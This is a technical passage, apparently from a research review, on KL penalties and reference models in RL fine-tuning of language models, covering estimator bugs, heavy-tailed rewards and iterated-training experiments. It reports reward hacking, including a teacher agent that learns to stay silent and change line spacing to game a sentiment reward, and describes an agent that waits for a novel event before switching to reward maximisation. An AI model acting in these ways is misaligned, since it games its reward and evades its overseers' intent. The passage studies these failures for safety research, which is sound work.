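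In a conversation with many scored turns, R is the range of the total reward, so it grows with the number of turns. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent that earned up to 1 point for every reply it drew from a simulated student. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed a fixed KL penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all, so Cohen and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the KL of the whole conversation.

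### Penalties averaged over tokens

The KL in the proof is the sum over all tokens in an answer. If the code averages it over the L tokens while the reward still counts once per answer, the penalty becomes L times weaker and the cap becomes L·R/β. For 1,000-token answers with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 10,000 nats instead of 10.

Averaging the KL penalty over an answer's tokens doesn't change its balance with the reward if the reward is averaged the same way. In the version of GRPO in *Rubric Rewards*, both terms are averaged over the answer's tokens, so β keeps its strength. *SmartThinker* (2026) divides both by the number of tokens in the whole group, which has the same result when answers have equal lengths. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes the objective with the reward term averaged but the KL summed over the whole answer. Taken literally, this makes the penalty L times stronger,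 where L is the number of tokens in the answer. Copying a value of β from one codebase to another can therefore change the cap by a factor of L in either direction.

A KL of 0.01 nats per token in a training log looks negligible, but it adds up to 50 nats over a 5,000-token answer.

### Estimators that change the penalty

The exact KL over whole answers requires a sum over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from samples. The plain estimator is log(π/π0) for a sampled answer. A popular low-noise estimator adds π0/π − 1, which averages to zero and cancels some of the noise. Both give the right KL on average, but training also needs the slope of the KL as the model changes. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that code can get this slope wrong even when it estimates the KL correctly.

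A change to the model affects the KL by altering both the log ratio of each answer and how often each answer comes up. If the developer puts the KL estimate directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the software accounts only for the change in log ratios. With the plain estimator, the effect of that change averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and no restraint at any β. With the low-noise estimator, it gives the slope of KL(π0‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π0).

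For a single choice, Tang and Munos give the optimum under this reversed penalty as

π(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy doesn't obey the R/β cap. Suppose cheating earns 1, honesty earns 0 and β = 0.1, so that the cap is 10 nats.

| Cheating under π0 | Cheating, correct penalty | Drift (nats) | Cheating, reversed penalty | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
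| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 6.4 | 90% | 5.9 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.19 | 90% | 12.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 90% | 18.3 |

The reversed KL penalty barely increases when a rare answer becomes common. It only keeps honest answers from falling below a tenth of their original probability.

Language models generate an answer one token at a time, and the usual code applies the estimator to each token separately. Tang and Munos show that such a loss ignores how an early token changes the divergence at later ones, so the update follows at best part of the gradient of the whole answer's KL. They say these problems arise in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries.

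The developer can also subtract the KL estimate from the reward. Training then accounts for the change in how often answers come up, but not for the change in each answer's estimate. This is enough for the plain log-ratio estimator, because the change it leaves out averages to zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* tests the options on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition maths.

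| Estimator | Placement | Slope | Training at β from 0.05 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Plain | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable at many values |
| Low-noise | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every value |
| Low-noise | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

The collapse in the third row occurs because the low-noise estimate is never negative. It therefore lowers the reward even of a token that has become rarer than it was under the original model, which can make the token rarer still. The plain estimate is negative for such a token, so it raises the token's reward and pulls its probability back up.

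The two stable options differed in accuracy. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with the plain estimator in the reward scored higher than the one trained with the low-noise estimator in the loss, by a relative 6% on maths tests and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These results favour the option with the correct slope, but accuracy does not measure drift. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct slope if the current model generated the answers. When an older version generated them, as is common in large training runs, none of the four options is exact.

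Some code also clips the log ratio so that a few extreme samples don't dominate the update. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that clipping reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more data can't remove. This error can make the cap fail. If the code clips an answer's log ratio at τ, the penalty on that answer is at most β·τ. Suppose β = 0.1, τ = 5, and a model always gives a cheating answer that earns reward 1 but that the original model gives one time in a million. After the penalty, the new model scores 0.5, while the original scores about 0. The new model's drift is 13.8 nats, past the 10-nat cap. Without clipping, it would score −0.38.

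A developer can catch all these errors with the per-round check described earlier, as long as it sums the plain, unclipped log ratios over whole answers. The check depends on what the trained model does, so it works even if the training code computed the wrong gradient.

### Prompts outside the average

The proof bounds only the average drift over the training prompts, so drift on some prompts can be much larger. Suppose the average reward has risen by 0.3 at β = 0.1, which allows 3 nats of average drift. If the model has moved 1 nat on 99% of prompts, it could have moved 201 nats on the remaining 1%.

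Deployment can also change the mix of prompts. If no kind of prompt is more than 20 times as common in use as it was in training, average drift in use is at most 20 times the training average. The objective has no KL term for kinds of prompts that never appeared in training, so the cap does not limit drift on them. The model may still stay close to the original on those prompts because its behaviour generalises, but this needs to be measured.

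Tang, Chen and He derive a similar result for errors in the reward model. The average error in use is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by one factor for the shift in prompts and another for the shift in answers. Each factor is a root-mean-square ratio of new to old probabilities. If database questions are 1% of the training prompts but 20% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 2.2. The optimum in the three-answer example has an answer factor of 3.7. With both shifts, an error of 0.05 on the training data could grow to an average of up to 0.40 in use, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

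The answer factor depends on squared density ratios, so a KL cap alone doesn't limit it. At the exact optimum, the factor is at most exp(R/(2β)) because no density ratio exceeds exp(R/β).

### Runs with no penalty, or a changing one

Setting β to zero removes the cap. This is now common when training models on automatic checks of maths or code, and when training agents that use tools. Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. This also removes the need to run the reference model, according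 to *SmartThinker*.

Lambert defends the trend by arguing that automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. But a test suite that accepts cheating programs is still a faulty reward. He also cites evidence that RL on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original even without a penalty. This tendency may keep drift low in practice, but it doesn't set a limit. Newer methods, such as Zhang's, mostly restrain the model's distance from the version that generated the data. That version keeps changing, so total drift has no R/β cap.

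Other developers let β vary. The first to apply RL from human feedback to language models set a target KL and used a controller to reach it. After each update, the controller divides the gap between the measured KL and the target by the target, clips the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the clipped value. β therefore changes by at most 2% per update and takes at least 35 updates to double.

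Adjusting β to keep drift near a target makes that target, rather than R/β, the intended limit. If the reward range R triples, β rises until drift returns to the target, so the developer doesn't need to know R. But the controller raises β only after drift has passed the target, and lowers it whenever drift is below the target. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the original model already passes 70% of the tests on a prompt, so drift at the optimum can't exceed 0.36 nats. β then falls by 2% at every update, and after 1,000 updates it is less than two billionths of its starting value. If the reward changes at that point, the penalty barely limits drift until β recovers.

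Decreasing β on a schedule can also remove the cap. Ackermann and colleagues tested a schedule that keeps the original reference but uses β/i in round i. Each round's exact optimum is the same as if the developer had moved the reference every round, and the cap grows to i·R/β.

### A small drift toward the wrong thing

Even if the reward range is fixed, the code is correct and the cap holds, the reward can favour the wrong answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into true quality and a spurious part, both of which appear in the exponent of the tilted policy.

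For example, suppose half the reward is for quality and half is for a confident tone. Plain answers have a quality of 0.8 and no confident tone, so they get a reward of 0.4. Confident answers have a quality of 0.6 and the full score for tone, so they get 0.8. The original model gives plain answers 90% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimal model gives confident answers 45% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.78 to 0.71 while the reward rises. Drift is 0.41 nats, far below the cap of 2.

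A frozen reference stops the decline there, whereas a moving one would let quality fall toward 0.6. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do without fixing the fault. The paper recommends correcting the reward directly.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

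Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues call an extreme case "catastrophic Goodhart", in which a model with almost no KL divergence from the original gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than the original.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the reward as true value plus an error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise. The paper's first theorem states that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

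The proof moves a small amount of probability onto very high rewards. If a model draws a share c/t of its answers from those that score above t, its average reward rises by at least about c, because each of these answers is worth at least t. Its KL divergence from the original model is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of scoring above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

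Suppose the original model's answers receive a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy that receives a reward above 1,000 on 1% of its answers raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. A policy that receives a reward above a million on one answer in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the original model's rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

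At such a small KL, nearly all the answers are the same as before. If true value is light-tailed, its average can barely change, so the huge gain in reward must come from error in the reward. "Catastrophic" here means that training brings no benefit, not necessarily that it causes a disaster. The few altered answers could still be dangerous, and in the second policy their frequency has risen from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000.

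Raising β doesn't help when the reward r is heavy-tailed. The constant Z in the tilted policy is the average of exp(r/β), which is then infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Quantilizers can also lose their benefit. Kwa and colleagues study the policy that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, which is a quantilizer with a small q. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average true value to its original level. An extremely high score then nearly always comes from a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. The quantilizer's 1/q bound on expected harm still holds, but the developer gets no improvement in average true value.

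If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail if error and true value aren't independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution and the score is exact, except for answers with true value between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre answers, so selecting for high scores can't raise average true value much above 1.

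### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

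They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out others that would raise the reward more for the same divergence.

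The theorem does not apply when the reward is bounded, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and the R/β cap already requires a bounded reward. If rewards span a range of R, the √(KL/2) bound given earlier limits the gain in average reward to R·√(KL/2). If the developer clips rewards to a range of 10, the policy at 0.0003 nats can gain at most 0.12. But the limit on rewards has to be tight compared with ordinary scores. With clipping at 1,000 in the earlier example, a model can still gain about 10 at a KL of 0.15 nats.

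The bound must also apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward. A few extreme answers can raise that average as high as needed, after which reducing the KL improves the objective most. Nearly all solutions that score well on it therefore add no true value. Clipping also discards useful information when the large values are real. For example, clipping a trading agent's rewards can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so the agent isn't trained to treat the ruinous loss as worse.

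In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose changing the penalty rather than the reward. They use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. It equals KL at order 1 and the logarithm of one plus the χ² divergence at order 2. As the order rises, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer limits. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed divergence limit keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The class excludes power laws such as 1/t³. The bound also stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but not substantial ones.

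In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a reward made heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. A stronger reward model's score stood in for true quality. This score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw the same pattern when they trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model without stretching the reward scores. All the main runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for orders above 1, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

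Other guarantees for KL-regularised learning still do not cover heavy-tailed noise. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) allows for errors in the learned model but assumes the noise is light-tailed, and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### When the original model is only an imitation

A cap on drift from π0 is useful only if π0 is trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict what trustworthy people do may be a poor choice for π0, even if those people would never misbehave.

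The argument concerns an idealised predictor that assigns weight to every possible program for generating human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For every program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some event occurs for the first time, and then switches to maximising reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. When the event occurs, the predictor still gives the switch a probability of around 2^−Δ.

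An RL agent can wait for an event that has never happened before and then switch to reward-maximising behaviour. The switch incurs a one-time KL penalty of about Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats. Afterwards, the predictor assigns high probability to more reward-maximising behaviour, so the agent can continue with little further penalty. More training data doesn't solve the problem, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

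The size of Δ determines whether a cap prevents this. A lifetime cap of 10 nats would block a switch that takes 500 bits (347 nats), but a cap of 1,000 nats would not. Cohen and colleagues accept that a tight enough limit works, but R for an agent's whole lifetime may be large, and a small β makes the cap even larger.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a hard limit of 20 nats on each conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it behaved this way less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred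 the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85%.

Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. Making the conversation longer with the same limit on total KL lowered the KL per token, but the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

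A divergence of 10 nats can correspond to selecting one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations looks like this, so the agent had probably moved further from the human data than from the model of that data. The experiment shows that a simple, unhelpful pattern can have a small KL divergence from a predictive model. It doesn't confirm the theory's further claim that highly rewarded strategies tend to be simple, because silence happened to earn high reward in this task.

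The argument is weaker if the developer trusts π0 because they tested the model itself. Even so, a few thousand test answers provide little evidence about behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 answers, and a 10-nat cap allows training to make such behaviour routine.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. It is built from a set of plausible models of the trusted people, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If one of the models is correct, the anchor never gives an action more probability than the people would, so any policy within a KL limit of the anchor is within the same limit of the people. The anchor's probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this anchor for a large model.

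They still consider it better to limit KL than total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even with a perfect model of the trusted people. A finite KL at least guarantees that anything impossible under the original model stays impossible.

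### Faults the original model already has

A frozen reference can also preserve some of the original model's faults. Suppose π0 gives harmful advice in 5% of its answers, and an accurate reward gives those answers 0 and all others 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives harmful advice 1.9% of the time, however many rounds are run. At β = 0.434, which gives the same density-ratio limit as a 0.1-quantilizer for this reward range, the rate is 0.5%. The quantilizer would eliminate the harmful answers, because it discards everything below its cutoff.

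With a reference that moves every round, the rate of harmful advice at β = 1 would fall to about 0.7% after two rounds and 0.0002% after ten. Changes accumulate across rounds when the reference moves, which makes training more effective if the reward is right but also more dangerous if it is wrong. If the reward can't detect the harmful advice, training won't push the rate down with either kind of reference.

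## What do experiments with fixed and updated references show?

The main experiments on repeated training show that restarting each round from the original model limits reward hacking and usually keeps unwanted traits from growing, and that moving the reference often produces a more capable model. But they don't test the R/β cap, and the restart experiments change the starting weights and the reference together. Most of the experiments that change only the reference report test scores, not drift.

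### Restarting or continuing in RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a 410-million-parameter policy, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and they trained a much smaller reward model on those choices. They then trained the policy against the small reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. If the small model's scores rose while the gold model's fell, the policy was exploiting errors in its reward.

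The experiment compared starting each round from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, and from weights partway between the previous round's start and end. Most settings had eight random seeds.

Round one is the same in all three. The policy improved at first, but once it had drifted past about 200 nats its gold score collapsed and fell below zero. After that the results diverged:

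- Restarted policies improved in every round, although the gains shrank after the third. In round four they kept positive gold scores even at high KL.
- Continued policies exploited the reward again in round two and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.
- Interpolated policies improved steadily on average but didn't catch up with the restarted ones, and the seeds that had gone most wrong stayed bad.

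The continued and interpolated policies also began each later round far from the original model, because they carried over the drift from earlier rounds.

Restarting worked well because each fresh policy trained against a better reward model. The small reward model learned from the latest policy's answers, including those that had exploited the previous reward model. Part of the improvement came from more data, since the best reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds. But restarted policies also improved when the amount of data stayed constant.

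Restarting means each policy has to relearn everything within the same 6,000 steps, so Wolf and colleagues call it limited, though also the most robust choice. They suggest that interpolation could catch up over more rounds. Interpolation also benefited substantially from a larger reward model.

The KL penalty can't explain much of this, because it was nearly absent. Its strength was 0.0001, so 200 nats of drift lowered the objective by only 0.02. For a reward model trained on comparisons, a difference of 0.02 means the higher-scoring answer is preferred 50.5% of the time. With a reward range of 1, the cap with a frozen reference would be 10,000 nats. The answers had at most 256 tokens, so a policy could reach that cap only if its typical token had a probability of about one in 10¹⁷ under the original model.

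The reference was the original model in the restarted runs and each round's starting point in the interpolated runs, of which continuing is the extreme case. But the penalty was so weak that the choice of reference could hardly matter, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the penalty. It is good evidence for restarting the weights when the reward model improves between rounds.

### Do seeded traits grow?

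*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's traits grow stronger when it trains on its own answers. The researchers seeded models with one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). They then trained each model on its predecessor's output for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

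The DPO experiments covered four of the traits and used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the newer version better. Some runs continued from the latest weights and others restarted from the initial model.

With continued training, the lucky trait grew in all 15 runs that used 80 or more answer pairs per cycle, at every penalty strength from 0.025 to 0.4. Bliss grew strongly and misanthropy moderately. The misalignment trait, which came from examples of risky financial advice, barely rose. With restarts, traits mostly stayed level. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

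Most of the continued models still read well. Coherence fell sharply in only three of the lucky runs, all with at least 120 pairs per cycle and a β of 0.05 or less. But the judge's coherence score didn't capture a subtler decline. In a representative run, sentences had become much shorter by the fourth cycle, and some models became repetitive in style. Roe and colleagues consider continued DPO the most worrying of their settings, because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work.

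Each cycle used its starting model as the reference. Restarting therefore kept the reference fixed, while continuing updated it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting weights.

The mathematics of the tilted policy suggests that the starting weights mattered more. Given enough data, DPO fits a reward equal to the log odds that an answer is the preferred one. Since the preferred answers came from πt−1 and the rejected ones from π0, that reward is log(πt−1/π0), up to a constant. The exact optimum of a restarted cycle is then

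πt ∝ π0·(πt−1/π0)^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, this raises the previous density ratio to the tenth power, apart from the normalising constant. A continued cycle would raise it to the eleventh. If every cycle had reached its optimum, a trait would have grown very rapidly in both kinds of run. The frozen reference wouldn't have prevented this, because the reward range grows with the drift, which raises the R/β cap.

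The restarted models probably avoided amplification because each cycle was short. The main runs made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs, two at a time, which is only 20 to 80 updates. Those small changes add up when training continues from cycle to cycle, but restarting discards them. The exception partly fits this explanation, since it used 600 pairs and a learning rate that didn't decay. But longer or more aggressive training doesn't necessarily bring the amplification back. At a higher learning rate, most of the restarted models became incoherent instead.

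For comparison, the same study tested plain imitation, where each model trained on all of its predecessor's answers without filtering. A model that perfectly imitates its own unfiltered answers doesn't change. In practice, traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Restarting every cycle from the initial model didn't remove it because the training text carried the trait.

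Amplification under imitation was rare and hard to repeat. When the models trained on free-form documents, it appeared in 12 of 270 runs. The researchers also repeated several chat-training runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. It recurred in 43 of 170 attempts that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained the seeded model. When amplification did occur, coherence usually collapsed, and in one case the model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

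Continuing from the latest weights made little difference under imitation. A continued version of the document experiment produced no significant amplification, and the hopelessness trait behaved similarly with either starting point. So continuing from the latest weights doesn't seem to make a trait grow unless training also pushes in the same direction every cycle, as the DPO pairs did.

### Changing the reference in maths training

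An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reference model. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve maths problems using a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and they trained it with a form of DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The reference for the KL term was either the original fine-tuned model in every round or the previous round's model.

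The last column of the table applies the β/T rule for exact optima to the three rounds.

| Reference | β | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | Equivalent frozen β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before DPO | – | 77.5% | 46.1% | – |
| Frozen | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% | 0.1 |
| Moving | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% | 0.003 |
| Moving | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% | 0.033 |
| Moving | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% | 0.167 |

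At β = 0.1, the moving reference did better by 4.0 and 3.2 points. These gaps are larger than the choice of test questions would normally produce, but each figure comes from a single training run.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that updating the reference amounts to optimising the reward without a penalty. They think this is less risky in maths than in chat, because checking the final answer is more accurate than using a learned reward model. They cite earlier work in which chat models still improved round after round with the original model kept as the reference.

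The last row of the table counts against the obvious explanation for the gap, a weaker overall penalty. Three rounds at β = 0.1 with a moving reference do correspond to a frozen β of 0.033. But three rounds at 0.5 correspond to a frozen β of 0.167, which is a stronger penalty than the frozen run's 0.1, and that model still scored 2.9 and 1.7 points higher than the frozen one. If both had reached their exact optima, the model with the moving reference should have gained less.

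The frozen run also ended below the model from round one, where the two methods are identical. That model scored 81.5% and 49.1%. The decline is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the frozen run was settling at a better optimum. The gap between the methods more likely comes from how training proceeds than from where the exact optimum lies.

This kind of training has no finite optimum. Correct solutions won every comparison, so a wider reward gap always fits the data better. R therefore has no upper limit, and R/β doesn't cap the drift even with a frozen reference. Early stopping limited the drift. The researchers kept the version that did best on a reserved set of problems, usually after 150 to 600 steps.

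The choice of β also affected the next round's data. With β at 0.01, the model improved most in round one but quickly lost diversity, so its later batches were less varied. At 0.5, each round improved it less. Over the main run, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% to 76% while the solutions became more alike. Taking a third of each batch from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%.

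Training mostly made the model produce good solutions more often and didn't enable it to solve new problems. When each model had more than 16 attempts per problem and needed only one to be right, the trained models did about as well as the starting model. Reweighting the original model's answers would produce this result, but the study didn't measure how far the probabilities had moved.

### Resetting the reference during RL

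Ackermann and colleagues compared a frozen reference model with a periodically reset one in GRPO training. The trained model's weights carried over from one reset to the next. The models learned to summarise forum posts, and a separate gold reward model judged their summaries against reference summaries.

| Model | Frozen reference, win rate | Reference resets, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
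| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In a plot of the smallest Pythia model's gold score against its KL from the initial model, no fixed β matched the resets, and neither did the β/i schedule, which has the same exact optimum in each round. Like the maths experiment, this suggests that a moving reference changes the course of training as well as the strength of the penalty. Measurements from one run support the flat-region explanation. After each reset, the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries fell as training continued after the reward levelled off. However, resets require many more training steps, so some of the benefit may come from longer training.

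The advantage didn't appear in every task. On AlpacaFarm instructions, three sizes of Qwen model had win rates of 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a frozen reference, and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets. In the summarisation task, adding resets to DPO changed the win rate by less than two points in either direction. The effect was much larger in the maths experiment, which also used DPO but collected new answers between rounds.

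The summarisation result is mildly encouraging for safety, because moving the reference didn't worsen reward hacking and the gold score usually rose. But the gold model is itself a reward model, and average quality doesn't show whether a once-rare harmful answer has become common. Developers also reset the reference because the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs and slow learning, as *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports.

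### "Reference drift" in practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes failures in RL runs on one or a few GPUs. One of them is "reference drift", a slightly misleading name because the trained model drifts while the reference stays fixed.

The symptoms usually appear between steps 100 and 300. The training reward rises steadily, KL from the reference climbs without levelling off, and scores on a separate test fall. Verma blames a penalty that is too weak and recommends a β of at least 0.001. For a related failure, in which the model earns reward with repetitive nonsense, the recommended minimum is 0.005.

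If the reward range is 1 and the code sums KL over whole answers, those values cap the KL at 1,000 and 200 nats. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, gold scores had already collapsed at around 200 nats. These minimum values may help by slowing the drift, but the caps they imply are too loose to offer much protection.

The advice on refreshing the reference is less consistent. In the main text, Verma says that replacing it about every 100 steps is safe only if the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. Otherwise, Verma recommends keeping the original model as the reference, raising β or stopping earlier, because refreshing weakens the tie to the original model's abilities. The chapter's summary omits this condition and lists a refresh about every 100 steps as a fix.

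A developer who followed only the summary could hide the problem, because each refresh of the reference resets the measured KL to zero. The training log then looks healthy again, although the model is no closer to the original. Tracking total drift requires also logging the KL against π0. Verma's account is a useful record of what goes wrong, but it isn't a controlled comparison of fixed and updated references.

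### Drift and forgetting

A model that moves away from the original can also lose abilities that the new training doesn't exercise. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, some with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and others by imitating given answers. They measured how much each version had lost on unrelated benchmarks. Among versions equally good at the new task, those trained with GRPO had forgotten much less.

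The best predictor of forgetting was KL from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this KL alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, where the researchers could train to completion, such a curve accounted for 96%. The training method seemed to affect forgetting mainly by changing this KL. When the researchers trained the digit model to imitate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, it forgot even less than with RL.

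The RL runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL stays close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already gives, and they prove in a simplified setting that it converges to the closest policy that solves the task. With a pass-fail reward, training with a moving reference approaches the policy that has the least total drift among those that always pass. Even that policy can be far from the original model when passing answers are rare.

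*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO models had smaller KL and forgot less than models trained by imitation, but the link between KL and forgetting was weaker than in *RL's Razor*. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The KL estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the difference between the two papers.

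Both studies measure KL(π0‖π), the reverse of the direction used for total drift. This direction suits the study of forgetting because it averages over the original model's answers and rises when those answers become rare. But it barely rises when a model learns new behaviour, as the cheating example showed, so even when this KL is low, a model could have kept its old skills and picked up a dangerous habit.

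At the exact optimum with a frozen reference, R/β caps the KL divergence in both directions, because no answer's probability can fall below exp(−R/β) times its original value. This gives some reason to expect a strong frozen penalty to reduce forgetting as well. But both studies cover a single stage of training, so neither measures KL and forgetting over repeated rounds.

### What a test of the cap would need

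The cap is a theorem, so an experiment can only test whether ordinary training meets its conditions. Wolf and colleagues' setup would suit this test well, because their policies drifted past 200 nats when the penalty was negligible. If the developer kept one reward model throughout, clipped its scores to a range of 4 and set β to 0.1, the cap would be 40 nats, far below that drift.

One group of runs would start each round from the latest weights and keep the original model as the reference. If average drift exceeded 40 nats in any round, either the model would be scoring below the original on the penalised objective or the code would be computing the penalty wrongly. A second group would use the same β and also start each round from the latest weights, but would update the reference each round. Any systematic difference in drift between the two groups would then come from the reference rather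 than from restarting the weights.

Another group could update the reference over four rounds with β raised to 0.4. At the exact optimum, it would end with the same policy as the group with the frozen reference. Any difference between them would show how much the training path affects the result. The maths and summarisation results suggest this effect could be large.

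## Can the reference move without losing the cap?

The reference can move without losing the cap if every round also penalises divergence from the original model. If that penalty has strength β and a second penalty applies to divergence from the previous round's model, total drift at the exact optimum never exceeds R/β, even if the reward changes between rounds. But the model then can't move further from the original than a frozen reference would allow, and developers often move the reference so that it can.

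### Why developers reset the reference

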